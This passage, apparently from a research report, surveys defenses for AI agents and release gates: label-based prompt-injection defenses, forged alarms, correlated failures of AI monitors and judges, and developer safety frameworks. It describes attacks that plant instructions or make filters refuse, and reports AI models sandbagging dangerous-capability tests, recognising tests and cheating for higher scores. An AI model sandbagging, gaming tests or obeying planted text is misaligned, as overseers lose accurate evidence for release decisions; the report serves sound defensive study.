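| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
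| FIDES with label checks | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. With checks, none succeeded against either agent, but the average over the four settings fell from 84% to 42% for the ordinary agent. FIDES raised it to only 50%.

Label checks did not hurt the ordinary agent's travel work, because many travel tools may run on untrusted data as long as no secret leaks. The checks hurt banking and Slack work most. Many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, but after reading the file it is no longer allowed to schedule a payment. Costa and colleagues regard these refusals as correct because the gate cannot distinguish a genuine instruction in a file from a planted one, but for the user who asked for the payment, the refusal is a false block.

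By their classification, 20 of the 97 tasks require the planner to look at retrieved data before choosing its next step, so some loss is inevitable under this design. FIDES can reduce the loss by restricting the second model's answers to a fixed format, but the version they tested did not. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing the names of stored items. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES finished 68% of the travel tasks.

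These measurements may still understate how much harmless work the rules would block at a real company. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted only if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company that doesn't know where attacks will arrive would have to label more fields untrusted, and so would block more work.

### CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

In CaMeL (2025), the planner writes a complete program for the task before it sees any data, using only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. A second model handles the untrusted data as the program runs. Planted text can affect which of the program's branches the agent follows, but it cannot add a new one.

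*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured CaMeL's effect on task completion, using 112 professional tasks in which a lead agent delegates work to four specialists. Across five models, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because CaMeL planned without seeing intermediate results, so its program lacked a step that the task turned out to need. An ordinary agent could have added that step. The researchers switched off CaMeL's rules about what data each tool may receive, and those rules would presumably block more work.

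When each agent had its own CaMeL, the lead agent could still paste untrusted text into its instructions to a specialist, whose planner then treated the text as a request from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by sending data and instructions through separate channels, which lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

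Stronger models also have less to gain from the protection. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases per model, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Judged by this benchmark alone, CaMeL reduces the useful work GPT-5.5 completes without making it any safer. But the researchers warn that the zero doesn't show general immunity, because attackers who adapt have beaten every frontier model covered by large-scale tests. CaMeL's guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet, a benefit no benchmark can measure.

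### Asking a person only when necessary

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets the planner read untrusted text but hides whatever the next step does not need. A screener picks the parts of the session that matter for the next action. RTBAS gives the action the lowest trust label among those parts and blanks out anything less trusted. If the label is too low for the action, RTBAS asks the user. A bad choice by the screener can hide something useful or cause a needless question, but it can't open the gate, because the planner never sees the blanked text.

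Zhong and colleagues also used AgentDojo and GPT-4o, and had RTBAS refuse every action that would normally have needed the user's confirmation. Without an attack, the two versions of the screener lowered task completion by 10% and 7.4%, but on the Slack tasks completion fell to 22% and 33%. RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policy, though it failed to track one planted instruction in text that carried a trusted label.

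These losses are much smaller than those of FIDES. But each team chose its own labels and policies, so the difference may be due more to how much data each team distrusted than to how well its mechanism works.

RTBAS also asks the user fewer needless questions. It was tested on 37 shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks, written for the paper, in which an agent might reveal private data. A system that asked before every tool call asked needlessly in 11 of them. RTBAS did so in three or six, depending on the screener, but both versions also failed to ask in four tasks where they should have.

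Counting finished tasks can make label checks look worse than they are. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that earlier studies made an unfair comparison. The protected agent had to finish without human help, while the unprotected one could take any action, as if a person had approved it. In many products, an unprotected agent would instead need a person's approval before each consequential action.

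Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted how many approvals each agent needed, and how many AgentDojo tasks it could finish with none. These are their results with the model o3-mini:

| Agent | Approvals needed over all finished tasks | Tasks finished with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
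| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia, the team's own design, builds on FIDES by telling the agent about the labels and rules, so that it can plan with them in mind. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But a user who endorses the email carelessly authorises all ten tasks, including any that an attacker added.

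Label checks will make some tasks fail at a company that now lets its agents act freely, but at a company where a person approves every action, they will reduce how often that person is needed. The counts are based on the assumption that the person approves every harmless action and stops every attack. This is optimistic, since Anthropic's paid testers approved many dangerous commands. If people pay more attention when they are asked to approve fewer actions, the advantage of label checks is larger than the table shows.

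A narrower rule also needs fewer questions. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an experimental one for GitHub's command-line coding agent. It stops the agent from posting in public only if the session contains both untrusted text and private data, so an agent that works only on public code, or only on private code, never triggers it. But the labels are crude. Everything in a private repository counts as trusted, so the rule would miss an instruction pasted in from outside.

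### Can better tracking keep labels from sinking?

Dividing work among several agents can reduce how much harmless work is blocked, because an untrusted document lowers the label only of the agents that handle it or its results. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this with thousands of random tasks and no language model. Their labels marked data as sensitive instead of untrusted, but spread by the same rule. The labels reached a smaller share of the work when there were more agents, when agents could talk directly, and when a few agents held all the tools that introduced sensitive data.

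These choices make the system harder to monitor. If every agent can communicate with every other, five agents have 10 links to monitor and twenty have 190. Labels also kept spreading in an ideal network that linked only agents that needed each other's results, because a step that actually uses labelled data has to carry the label however the agents are arranged.

Another approach is to drop labels from inputs that did not influence the result. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels in one test but missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes. None of the 34 attack calls got through, but with so few attempts, the true success rate for attacks could be as high as 8%.

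*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) shows that many false alarms can be avoided. In 140 scenarios where untrusted text had no effect on the outcome, FIDES flagged 94 and the paper's own system, NeuroTaint, flagged one. NeuroTaint did worse where several sources covered the same topic, wrongly flagging all 14 such cases, compared with nine for FIDES. Although FIDES blocked a good deal of harmless work, it still missed harmful influence in 23 of 40 scenarios where untrusted text did steer the agent's choices. NeuroTaint missed it in three.

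*Sightline* and NeuroTaint both occasionally miss a real influence, so a gate that relied on them could no longer guarantee that untrusted evidence will never open it. An attacker could search for the cases they miss. A company might still accept this risk for an action it can undo, but the risk would not be worth taking for a release that reaches every user.

Fixed rules can block little harmless work if they fit the tasks. SEAgent, described in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives each agent, tool and database a permanent label and applies written rules to the paths that information takes between them. No attack succeeded in its tests, and the agent finished about as many tasks as an unprotected one. IsolateGPT, an earlier design, finished up to 34% fewer tasks and raised false alarms in up to 20% of those that needed several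 tools. Ji and colleagues measured attacks and ordinary work on different benchmarks, so they have not shown that the rules that stopped the attacks would allow the ordinary tasks in the same benchmark.

### When anyone can block

The attackers in all these tests wanted to make an agent do something. An attacker may instead want to stop it.

Attackers can make safety filters block harmless requests. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) generated harmless-looking strings of about 30 characters that made Llama Guard 3, a model that screens requests for danger, reject more than 97% of legitimate requests containing them. The attacker has to get the string into the victim's requests, for instance by offering a prompt template that contains it. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes a similar attack on systems that look up documents before they answer.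 Text planted in a document triggers the model's safety training, so the model refuses the user's question. Newer filters may resist these attacks, but anyone who can add text to a filter's input may still be able to trigger it.

Under the low-water-mark rule, an attacker could stop the agent from changing files for the rest of the session by leaving a polite comment on a bug report, even if the comment triggers no filter. FIDES prevents this by hiding the comment from the planner, unless the task depends on what the comment says.

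The chance of a false block at a release gate also grows with the number of people who hold a veto. Suppose each of the coding agent's 200,000 users can block an update with one complaint, and one user in 100,000 would file a false complaint out of malice or for fun. The chance that at least one user blocks the update is 86%.

### What each remedy gives up

The company can weaken forged alarms in several ways, and each also weakens some genuine ones.

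| Remedy | What a forger can still do | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Accept alarms only from verified users of the update | Join the trial or steal an account | Warnings from people who need anonymity or don't use the product |
| Limit the number of alarms per account | Use many accounts | Some warnings from a user who finds several faults |
| Review alarms without blocking | Fill the queue | Protection during the review |
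| Let blocks expire | File another alarm | Protection if nobody investigates in time |

Authentication works well against pranksters. If only the 2,000 accounts that already have the update can complain, the chance of a malicious block falls from 86% to 2%. It works less well against a rival, who can sign up for the trial. It also shuts out some people with important information, such as an employee who fears for their job or the owner of a website the agent has damaged.

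A **rate limit** meant to stop false alarms has to apply to each account separately. If the company accepted ten complaints a day in total, a forger could send ten false ones just after midnight and block every genuine complaint until the next day. Even a limit per account does little if a forger can easily create new accounts, so it depends on authentication.

**Review** prevents a forger from blocking the update, but the update keeps spreading while the analyst works. Suppose the product team adds 2,000 accounts a day and the analyst is four days behind. By the time the analyst confirms that the update deletes files, it has spread from 2,000 accounts to all 10,000 that the approver allowed. Blocking the update during the review would protect the other 8,000 accounts, but it would also let a forger delay a harmless update by four days.

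**Expiry** limits how long a false alarm can block an update, but it also lets the block lapse when nobody has learned anything about the update. The product team, which gains from the release, could get past a block just by keeping the analyst busy until the deadline. The company can reduce this danger by having someone with no stake in the release decide whether to renew each block shortly before it expires.

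These remedies work better together, with each alarm's effect depending on who could have forged it. An alarm from the evaluation server could block the update until someone with no stake in the release finds the cause. A complaint from a verified user could stop the team from adding accounts for up to three days. Anonymous complaints about an update, however many a forger sent, could together cause only a single one-day pause. After that, they would go to the analyst without stopping anything.

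This limit would have two drawbacks. First, if a prankster has already used up the one-day pause, a genuine anonymous warning no longer stops the update from spreading, although the approver's list still holds it to 10,000 accounts. Second, the gate loses part of its one-directional guarantee, because an alarm's label now affects how long it blocks the update. Relabelling the server's alarm as an anonymous complaint would turn an indefinite block into a one-day pause. The company therefore has to protect the labels on its alarms as carefully as those on its pass reports.

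## Do separate checkers fail separately?

A company that worries about both forged passes and forged alarms can require several checkers to agree instead of giving each one a veto. Clark and Wilson's separation of duties rests on a similar idea, since a fraud then needs more than one dishonest person. But neither arrangement protects a gate if the same trick fools every checker.

### How many passes to require

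Suppose n checkers each report a pass or an alarm, a forger controls at most t of the reports, and the other checkers are always right. The gate allows an update if it receives at least k passes.

If the update is dangerous, the honest checkers all raise alarms, so the gate receives at most t passes, all forged. The gate always blocks the update if k > t.

If the update is safe, all n − t honest checkers pass it, and the forger can at worst turn the other t reports into alarms. So the gate is certain to allow the update if n − t ≥ k.

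So k must be at least t + 1 and at most n − t, which is possible only if

n ≥ 2t + 1

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) takes this rule from the theory of distributed computing, where engineers have long had to combine reports from machines that may fail. When n is exactly 2t + 1, a simple majority is the only rule that meets both conditions.

The company needs three checkers, at least two of which must pass the update, to withstand one spoofed checker (t = 1). The table compares this rule with requiring all three to pass it. The last two columns assume that nothing is forged and that each checker independently misses 10% of dangerous updates and wrongly blocks 5% of safe ones.

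| Rule | Forged passes it withstands | Forged alarms it withstands | Dangerous updates allowed | Safe updates blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 0 | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Two of three | 1 | 1 | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 2 | 0 | 0.1% | 14.3% |

Requiring all three checkers to pass is the one-directional rule again, since any alarm blocks. It is the better choice if nobody forges alarms. More generally, if a forger can fake at most t₁ passes and at most t₂ alarms, the company needs n ≥ t₁ + t₂ + 1 checkers. Three checkers are enough for two forged passes and no forged alarms, or for one of each.

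The derivation assumes that every checker outside the forger's control is right. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) points out that AI validators can follow every rule and still jointly approve an invalid step, so the company has to allow for honest mistakes as well as forgeries.

It also has to count how many checkers one forgery can affect. With the update that leaked passwords, a single forged log caused all three checkers to pass it, so t was 3. The company would have needed seven checkers, four of them unaffected by the log.

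### When both checkers miss the same danger

Suppose two checkers each miss a danger with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. A yes-or-no event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the definition of correlation gives

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss p = 10% of dangers and their misses are independent, both miss the same danger 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, that rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, so the second checker catches only 45% of the dangers the first one misses, instead of 90%. Correlation increases joint misses by a larger factor when the checkers are better. If each misses only 1% of dangers, a correlation of 0.5 raises their joint misses about fiftyfold, from 0.01% to about 0.5%.

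Checkers can miss the same dangers even if they never communicate. Suppose a fifth of all dangers are hard to spot, and two checkers each miss a random half of the hard ones and catch everything else. Each checker misses 10% of all dangers. Both miss a quarter of the hard ones, which is 5% of all dangers, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

Software engineers have tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee published a theory of why such versions can fail together, and a year later Knight and Leveson found that independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026)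 reports that the 48 AI-written programs tended to fail together where the specification was hard or ambiguous, but that a vote among three still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira, 2026) reports a larger test on 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When one model wrote all five programs, the figure was below 30%.

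### What AI models get wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one set of results, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

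Models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. But accurate models also shared more mistakes than weak ones, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the same tendency with a score that adjusts for accuracy:

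κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

κ measures how much more two models agree than independent models with the same accuracies would. It is 0 for independent models and rises as models share more mistakes. Across 130 models, κ rose with capability, even though the researchers compared each model only with those of other developers. If the trend continues, a company that upgrades all of its AI checkers will make each one more accurate but also make their mistakes more similar.

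These two studies measure how often models choose the same wrong answer. A gate's checkers have only one wrong answer to a dangerous update, a pass, so the company mainly needs to know whether they go wrong on the same cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

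n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

If the average correlation stayed the same, adding more judges could not make the group worth more than about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, but even on those where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes.

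Choosing judges from different families did not help much. The three most correlated pairs each came from two different families, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the total to 1.9 votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data, had slightly better results. Its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 votes, with an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, so a judge from a second family added more than another from the first. Its panel also beat each individual judge, while Kohli's did not clearly do so.

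None of these tasks was a safety review, so the exact correlations may not apply to a release gate, but 0.3 to 0.5 is a more sensible starting assumption than zero.

### Judges that favour their own family

Shared blind spots also affect how a model grades another model's work. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade written answers from 39 models without an answer key. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the small Qwen model scored 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

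AI judges can favour answers from their own model family, but measuring this requires separating favouritism from answer quality. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four model families compare answers from the same families, in 9,312 judgments. Qwen looked heavily biased when the researchers measured how much more each judge liked its own family's answers than the others, largely because Qwen's answers were better. They then compared how different judges treated the *same* family, and found that every family got more support from its own judge than from the other three, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. But in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge was slightly harsher on its own family than other judges were.

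*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding who wrote medical answers removed only about 8% of the bias when models judged them.

The bias is worse when a model reviews what it has just done. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write code patches and rate them. When a model rated a patch in a fresh conversation, its ratings almost perfectly separated working patches from broken ones, scoring 0.99 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. When it rated the patch in the same reply that produced it, the score fell to 0.89. Telling a model that it had written something did not have this effect. A company can avoid most of the problem by opening a new conversation for each review, but it may never notice the problem if it tests its reviewers only on stored examples that other models wrote.

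### One text, many readers

The same sentence can also mislead several AI judges. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) added claims about the verdict to material that judges were inspecting. Confident claims that seemed to come from an expert swayed the judges most. On four of five datasets, the added claims led judges to condemn good work more easily than to approve bad work, so a forged alarm may mislead a panel more easily than a forged pass. Liu and Gao found the reverse in code audits.

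Newer models have the same weakness. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests on five 2026 language models acting as judges, and one appeal to authority biased all five. The judges' explanations would not reveal the cause either. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labels giving an answer's date or source shifted the verdicts of six judges, but the judges almost never mentioned the labels when explaining their verdicts.

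*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) therefore counts the faults needed to win approval, rather than the reviewers. If three of five reviewers must approve and three of them read the same faulty data feed, one fault is enough. The paper proves that adding reviewers while still requiring three approvals cannot raise this number, because any three that could approve before still can. To raise it, the company has to replace some of the shared evidence or require more approvals.

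Zanolini tested this idea on payments. Four small language models each checked a proposed payment separately against the invoice email, the company's accounting record and the supplier's website, making twelve checkers. Each checker read one of these sources and the paying agent's written justification. Attacks that reliably got fraudulent payments approved worked through one source and fooled only the checkers that read it. Attacks that blocked correct payments could work through the justification and so reach checkers of every source.

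A gate that required approvals based on at least two sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best rule that only counted approvals blocked 7.4% and was no safer. However, one attack persuaded so many checkers to block a correct payment that the remaining approvers all read the same source. No rule for combining the twelve verdicts could then have guaranteed both blocking frauds and allowing correct payments. Adding an ordinary program that compared the payment with the accounting record solved this for the attacks Zanolini tried, because nobody can persuade such a program. Three of the strongest closed models also ignored the planted text in all but one case.

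### Does a human restore independence?

People seem to make different mistakes from models on the same evidence. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested how well people and four AI models could tell real images from synthetic ones. Across 999 images, the correlation between two models' results was 0.66 to 0.84, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. If each checker missed 10% of dangers, pairing an AI with a human at a correlation of 0.3 would cut the misses to 3.7%, while pairing it with a second AI at 0.75 would cut them only to 7.8%.

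But human reviewers often miss far more than 10% of errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI panel's verdicts on teaching videos and caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted. Even if a reviewer like that were independent of an AI checker that misses 10%, the two together would miss 5.6%. Two AI checkers that each miss 10% would together miss about the same share if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

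Approval fatigue makes this worse, as it did for the paid testers who let most dangerous commands through. Letting people write their own rules about when to be asked for approval does not solve it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 148 actions that exceeded the agent's task went ahead under such rules, and the users had approved 133 of them when asked. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a gate which sends more actions to a reviewer who is getting tired can be less safe than one that sends fewer.

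Even a rested reviewer can repeat an AI's mistake after reading its summary. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who followed an agent's work through a list of steps and summaries missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but no more accurate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also warns that an attacker may tailor the summary to the reviewer.

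If the approver and the AI reviewer both accept whatever the agent's summary says, their errors have a correlation close to 1 and the approver's signature adds almost nothing. Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Here, the approver would examine the evidence and write down a decision before opening the AI reviewer's verdict. Ghanem predicts that this order makes human and machine errors less correlated, but nobody has tested this directly yet.

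### What real separation needs

Two checkers need different inputs, models, owners and incentives, because each protects against a different way of failing together.

**Inputs** matter most against forgery. He and Yu note that three different models reading the same corrupted feed can all fail from that one fault, while copies of one model reading separate feeds do not. A checker should also form its own view of the task. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) warns that a tester who reads the builder's code, explanation or tests may adopt the builder's misunderstanding. At the coding agent's gate, one tester could write tests from the specification before seeing the agent's work.

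Checkers that use different models share fewer honest mistakes, but adding a different method of checking can help more than adding a model from another supplier. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), two AI verifiers accepted all 24 evidence files in which researchers had planted a defect, while a simple rule-based program rejected all 24. The researchers had written the program to catch exactly those kinds of defect, so it would probably miss others. It works best alongside a model that can look for problems its rules don't cover.

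**Owners** must differ so that one intruder or manager cannot alter both results. Each signal's label lists everyone who could have forged it, and two checkers are separate only if their labels have no party in common (A ∩ B = ∅). An approver who reads only the evaluation server's report fails this test because the server's operators are in both labels. The approver's signature may be acceptable, but to count as a separate check it must rest on evidence that the operators do not control, such as a trial run by another team.

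Checkers who share an incentive, such as a launch bonus, can fail together even if they have nothing else in common. The industry standard for independent software verification, IEEE 1012, requires technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. Ghanem notes that two organisations can meet all three requirements and still use the same AI model.

### Measuring a pair of checkers

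The company can measure shared mistakes by planting known dangers in trial updates and giving each update to both checkers. If each checker misses 100 of 1,000 dangers, independent checkers should miss about 10 of the same ones, and checkers whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 should miss about 55 of the same ones. Finding 10 joint misses would put the true rate of joint misses between roughly 0.5% and 1.8%, which means a correlation of at most about 0.1. A small trial can't show that the correlation is this low, because with only 50 planted dangers, even checkers with a correlation of 0.5 have a 6% chance of no joint misses.

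Ghanem proposes a similar test for a builder and its checker. It divides the checker's miss rate on the builder's faults by its miss rate on other faults. If the AI reviewer misses 30% of the faults the coding agent wrote and 10% of those people planted, the ratio is 3, and the reviewer shares some of the agent's blind spots. The company should calculate the ratio separately for each kind of fault, keep the test cases secret and repeat the test whenever either model changes.

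The trial also needs to include safe updates, because *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that models' errors can be more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones, or the reverse. Two checkers may therefore miss the same dangerous updates even if they rarely raise the same false alarms.

Ordinary faults do not show what a forger could do, so the company should also forge each input in turn, both to make dangerous updates look safe and to make safe ones look dangerous, and record which checkers each forgery fools. If one forged log gets a dangerous update past both checkers, the gate should count their two passes as one, even if they rarely make the same mistake when nothing is forged.

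## Can a model's own test results count towards its release?

Even when the checkers at a release gate are independent, much of their evidence comes from the model's own behaviour in tests. The model can distort this evidence without altering any log by performing worse than it can. Underperforming gains the model nothing in a test of useful skills, but it lets the model pass a test for dangerous abilities, because a low score counts as a pass and any model can get a low score.

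### Why a success proves more than a failure

A *capability test* checks whether a model can do something, such as break into a well-defended computer. One genuine success is usually enough to show that it can. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the testers may have prompted it badly, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

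Even careful companies sometimes prompt their models badly in tests. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of release policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its tests lacked basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had hidden much ability, but the effect can be large. A model with a 5% chance of success on a single attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts, and someone misusing the model can try as often as they like.

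The asymmetry is a theorem for computer programs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads a program's code and must decide whether it will ever perform a forbidden operation. The gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until the violation occurs, but no set of rules can supply a checkable proof of safety for every safe program.

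For any program M, we can build a new program that runs M to the end and then performs the forbidden operation. The new program is safe exactly when M never finishes. If every safe program had a checkable proof of safety, the gatekeeper could search for that proof while also running M. Eventually either the search would find a proof or M would finish, so the gatekeeper would know whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program, so any sound set of rules must leave some safe programs without a proof.

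The theorem covers programs that may run forever. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, which included 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from programs built to exploit it, not from typical ones. A limit on running time makes every case decidable, but an always-correct checker then needs nearly all of that time for some programs. Language model testers have a similar problem because they can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts.

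### Models that recognise tests or cheat on them

Anthropic declines to guarantee in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it can always show its models will not commit serious sabotage. Its reason is that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". It recommends that developers of models that can automate AI research consider whether the models have manipulated much of the key evidence.

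Even a small chance of holding back limits how strongly failures can count as evidence that a model is incapable. If there is a 10% chance that a capable model would hold back in every test, then by the formula for forged passes, no number of failures can favour "incapable" by more than a factor of 10.

Models also cheat to score higher, as the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 security evaluation tried to do. Cheating on a test for dangerous abilities makes a model look more dangerous than it is and causes a false alarm, while cheating on a test of useful skills or good conduct produces a false pass. Testers therefore need to check how a model succeeded before they treat the success as proof of ability.

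### How developers' frameworks use test results

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve developers. A central element is the *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs new safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the clearest rule. The company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. Inconclusive evidence can also trigger a response. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models no higher than High for cybersecurity, but after later tests it announced that it could not rule out Critical ability. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company also paused its largest planned reinforcement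 learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

Anthropic used to have a similar rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 it replaced this with a more flexible policy. Anthropic now recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low, but does not commit to doing so if others don't.

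Negative results had also become harder to interpret. That same month, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead of relying on those assessments alone.

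Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning tests and a broader assessment that includes an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, the framework requires an internal body to approve a documented safety case before broad release. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The Decoder reports that at OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management makes the final decision.

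| Developer | What brings in safeguards | What can clear a model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A judgement that the model has crossed a threshold | An argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | A High or Critical rating | A lower rating, or a judgement that safeguards are sufficient | Management, with advice from the internal safety group |
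| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests and a broader assessment | An approved safety case | An internal governance body |

Software can run and score many of the tests, and OpenAI has said it wants automated tests that keep pace with frequent model updates. People still choose the tests, interpret the results and approve the release. This takes a lot of judgement, because some thresholds can't be settled by a single test. For example, a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

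The people who decide all work for a company that gains from the release. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, normally learn of the decision after the chief executive has approved the report. Their approval is necessary only when the case relies heavily on a comparison with the risks other developers already create. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, likewise finds that Google DeepMind relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. If only someone who cannot gain from the decision may raise trust, none of these approvals is enough, however good the tests are.

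In the European Union, a code of practice under the AI Act also applies to the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit the code and a Californian law. It keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and has chapters on model reporting, input from external experts and responsibility for managing risk. The code has therefore added duties around OpenAI's release decision, but the company still makes that decision itself.

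### Outside evaluators

In October 2026 Anthropic began to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company cannot veto publication.

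OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outside teams use their own methods to assess a particular ability or risk, such as deception. Their results supplement the company's tests under the Preparedness Framework.

Inside access matters because a company may be less certain in private than in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers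 more.

The distinction matters because Anthropic's policy sets one threshold at a doubling of the speed of AI progress. If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed it, and the public risk report leaves out important information, the policy requires an outside review. Anthropic therefore makes the judgement that triggers a review of its own work.

Evaluators may also see raw evidence that a release gate would otherwise lack. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' unedited written reasoning. That reasoning may include a suspicion that the task is a test, although a model can also recognise a test without writing that down.

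Before the METR team moved in, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not independent enough for the job. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic bars reviewers of its risk reports from having financial interests, family or romantic relationships, or shared homes, but not ordinary friendships.

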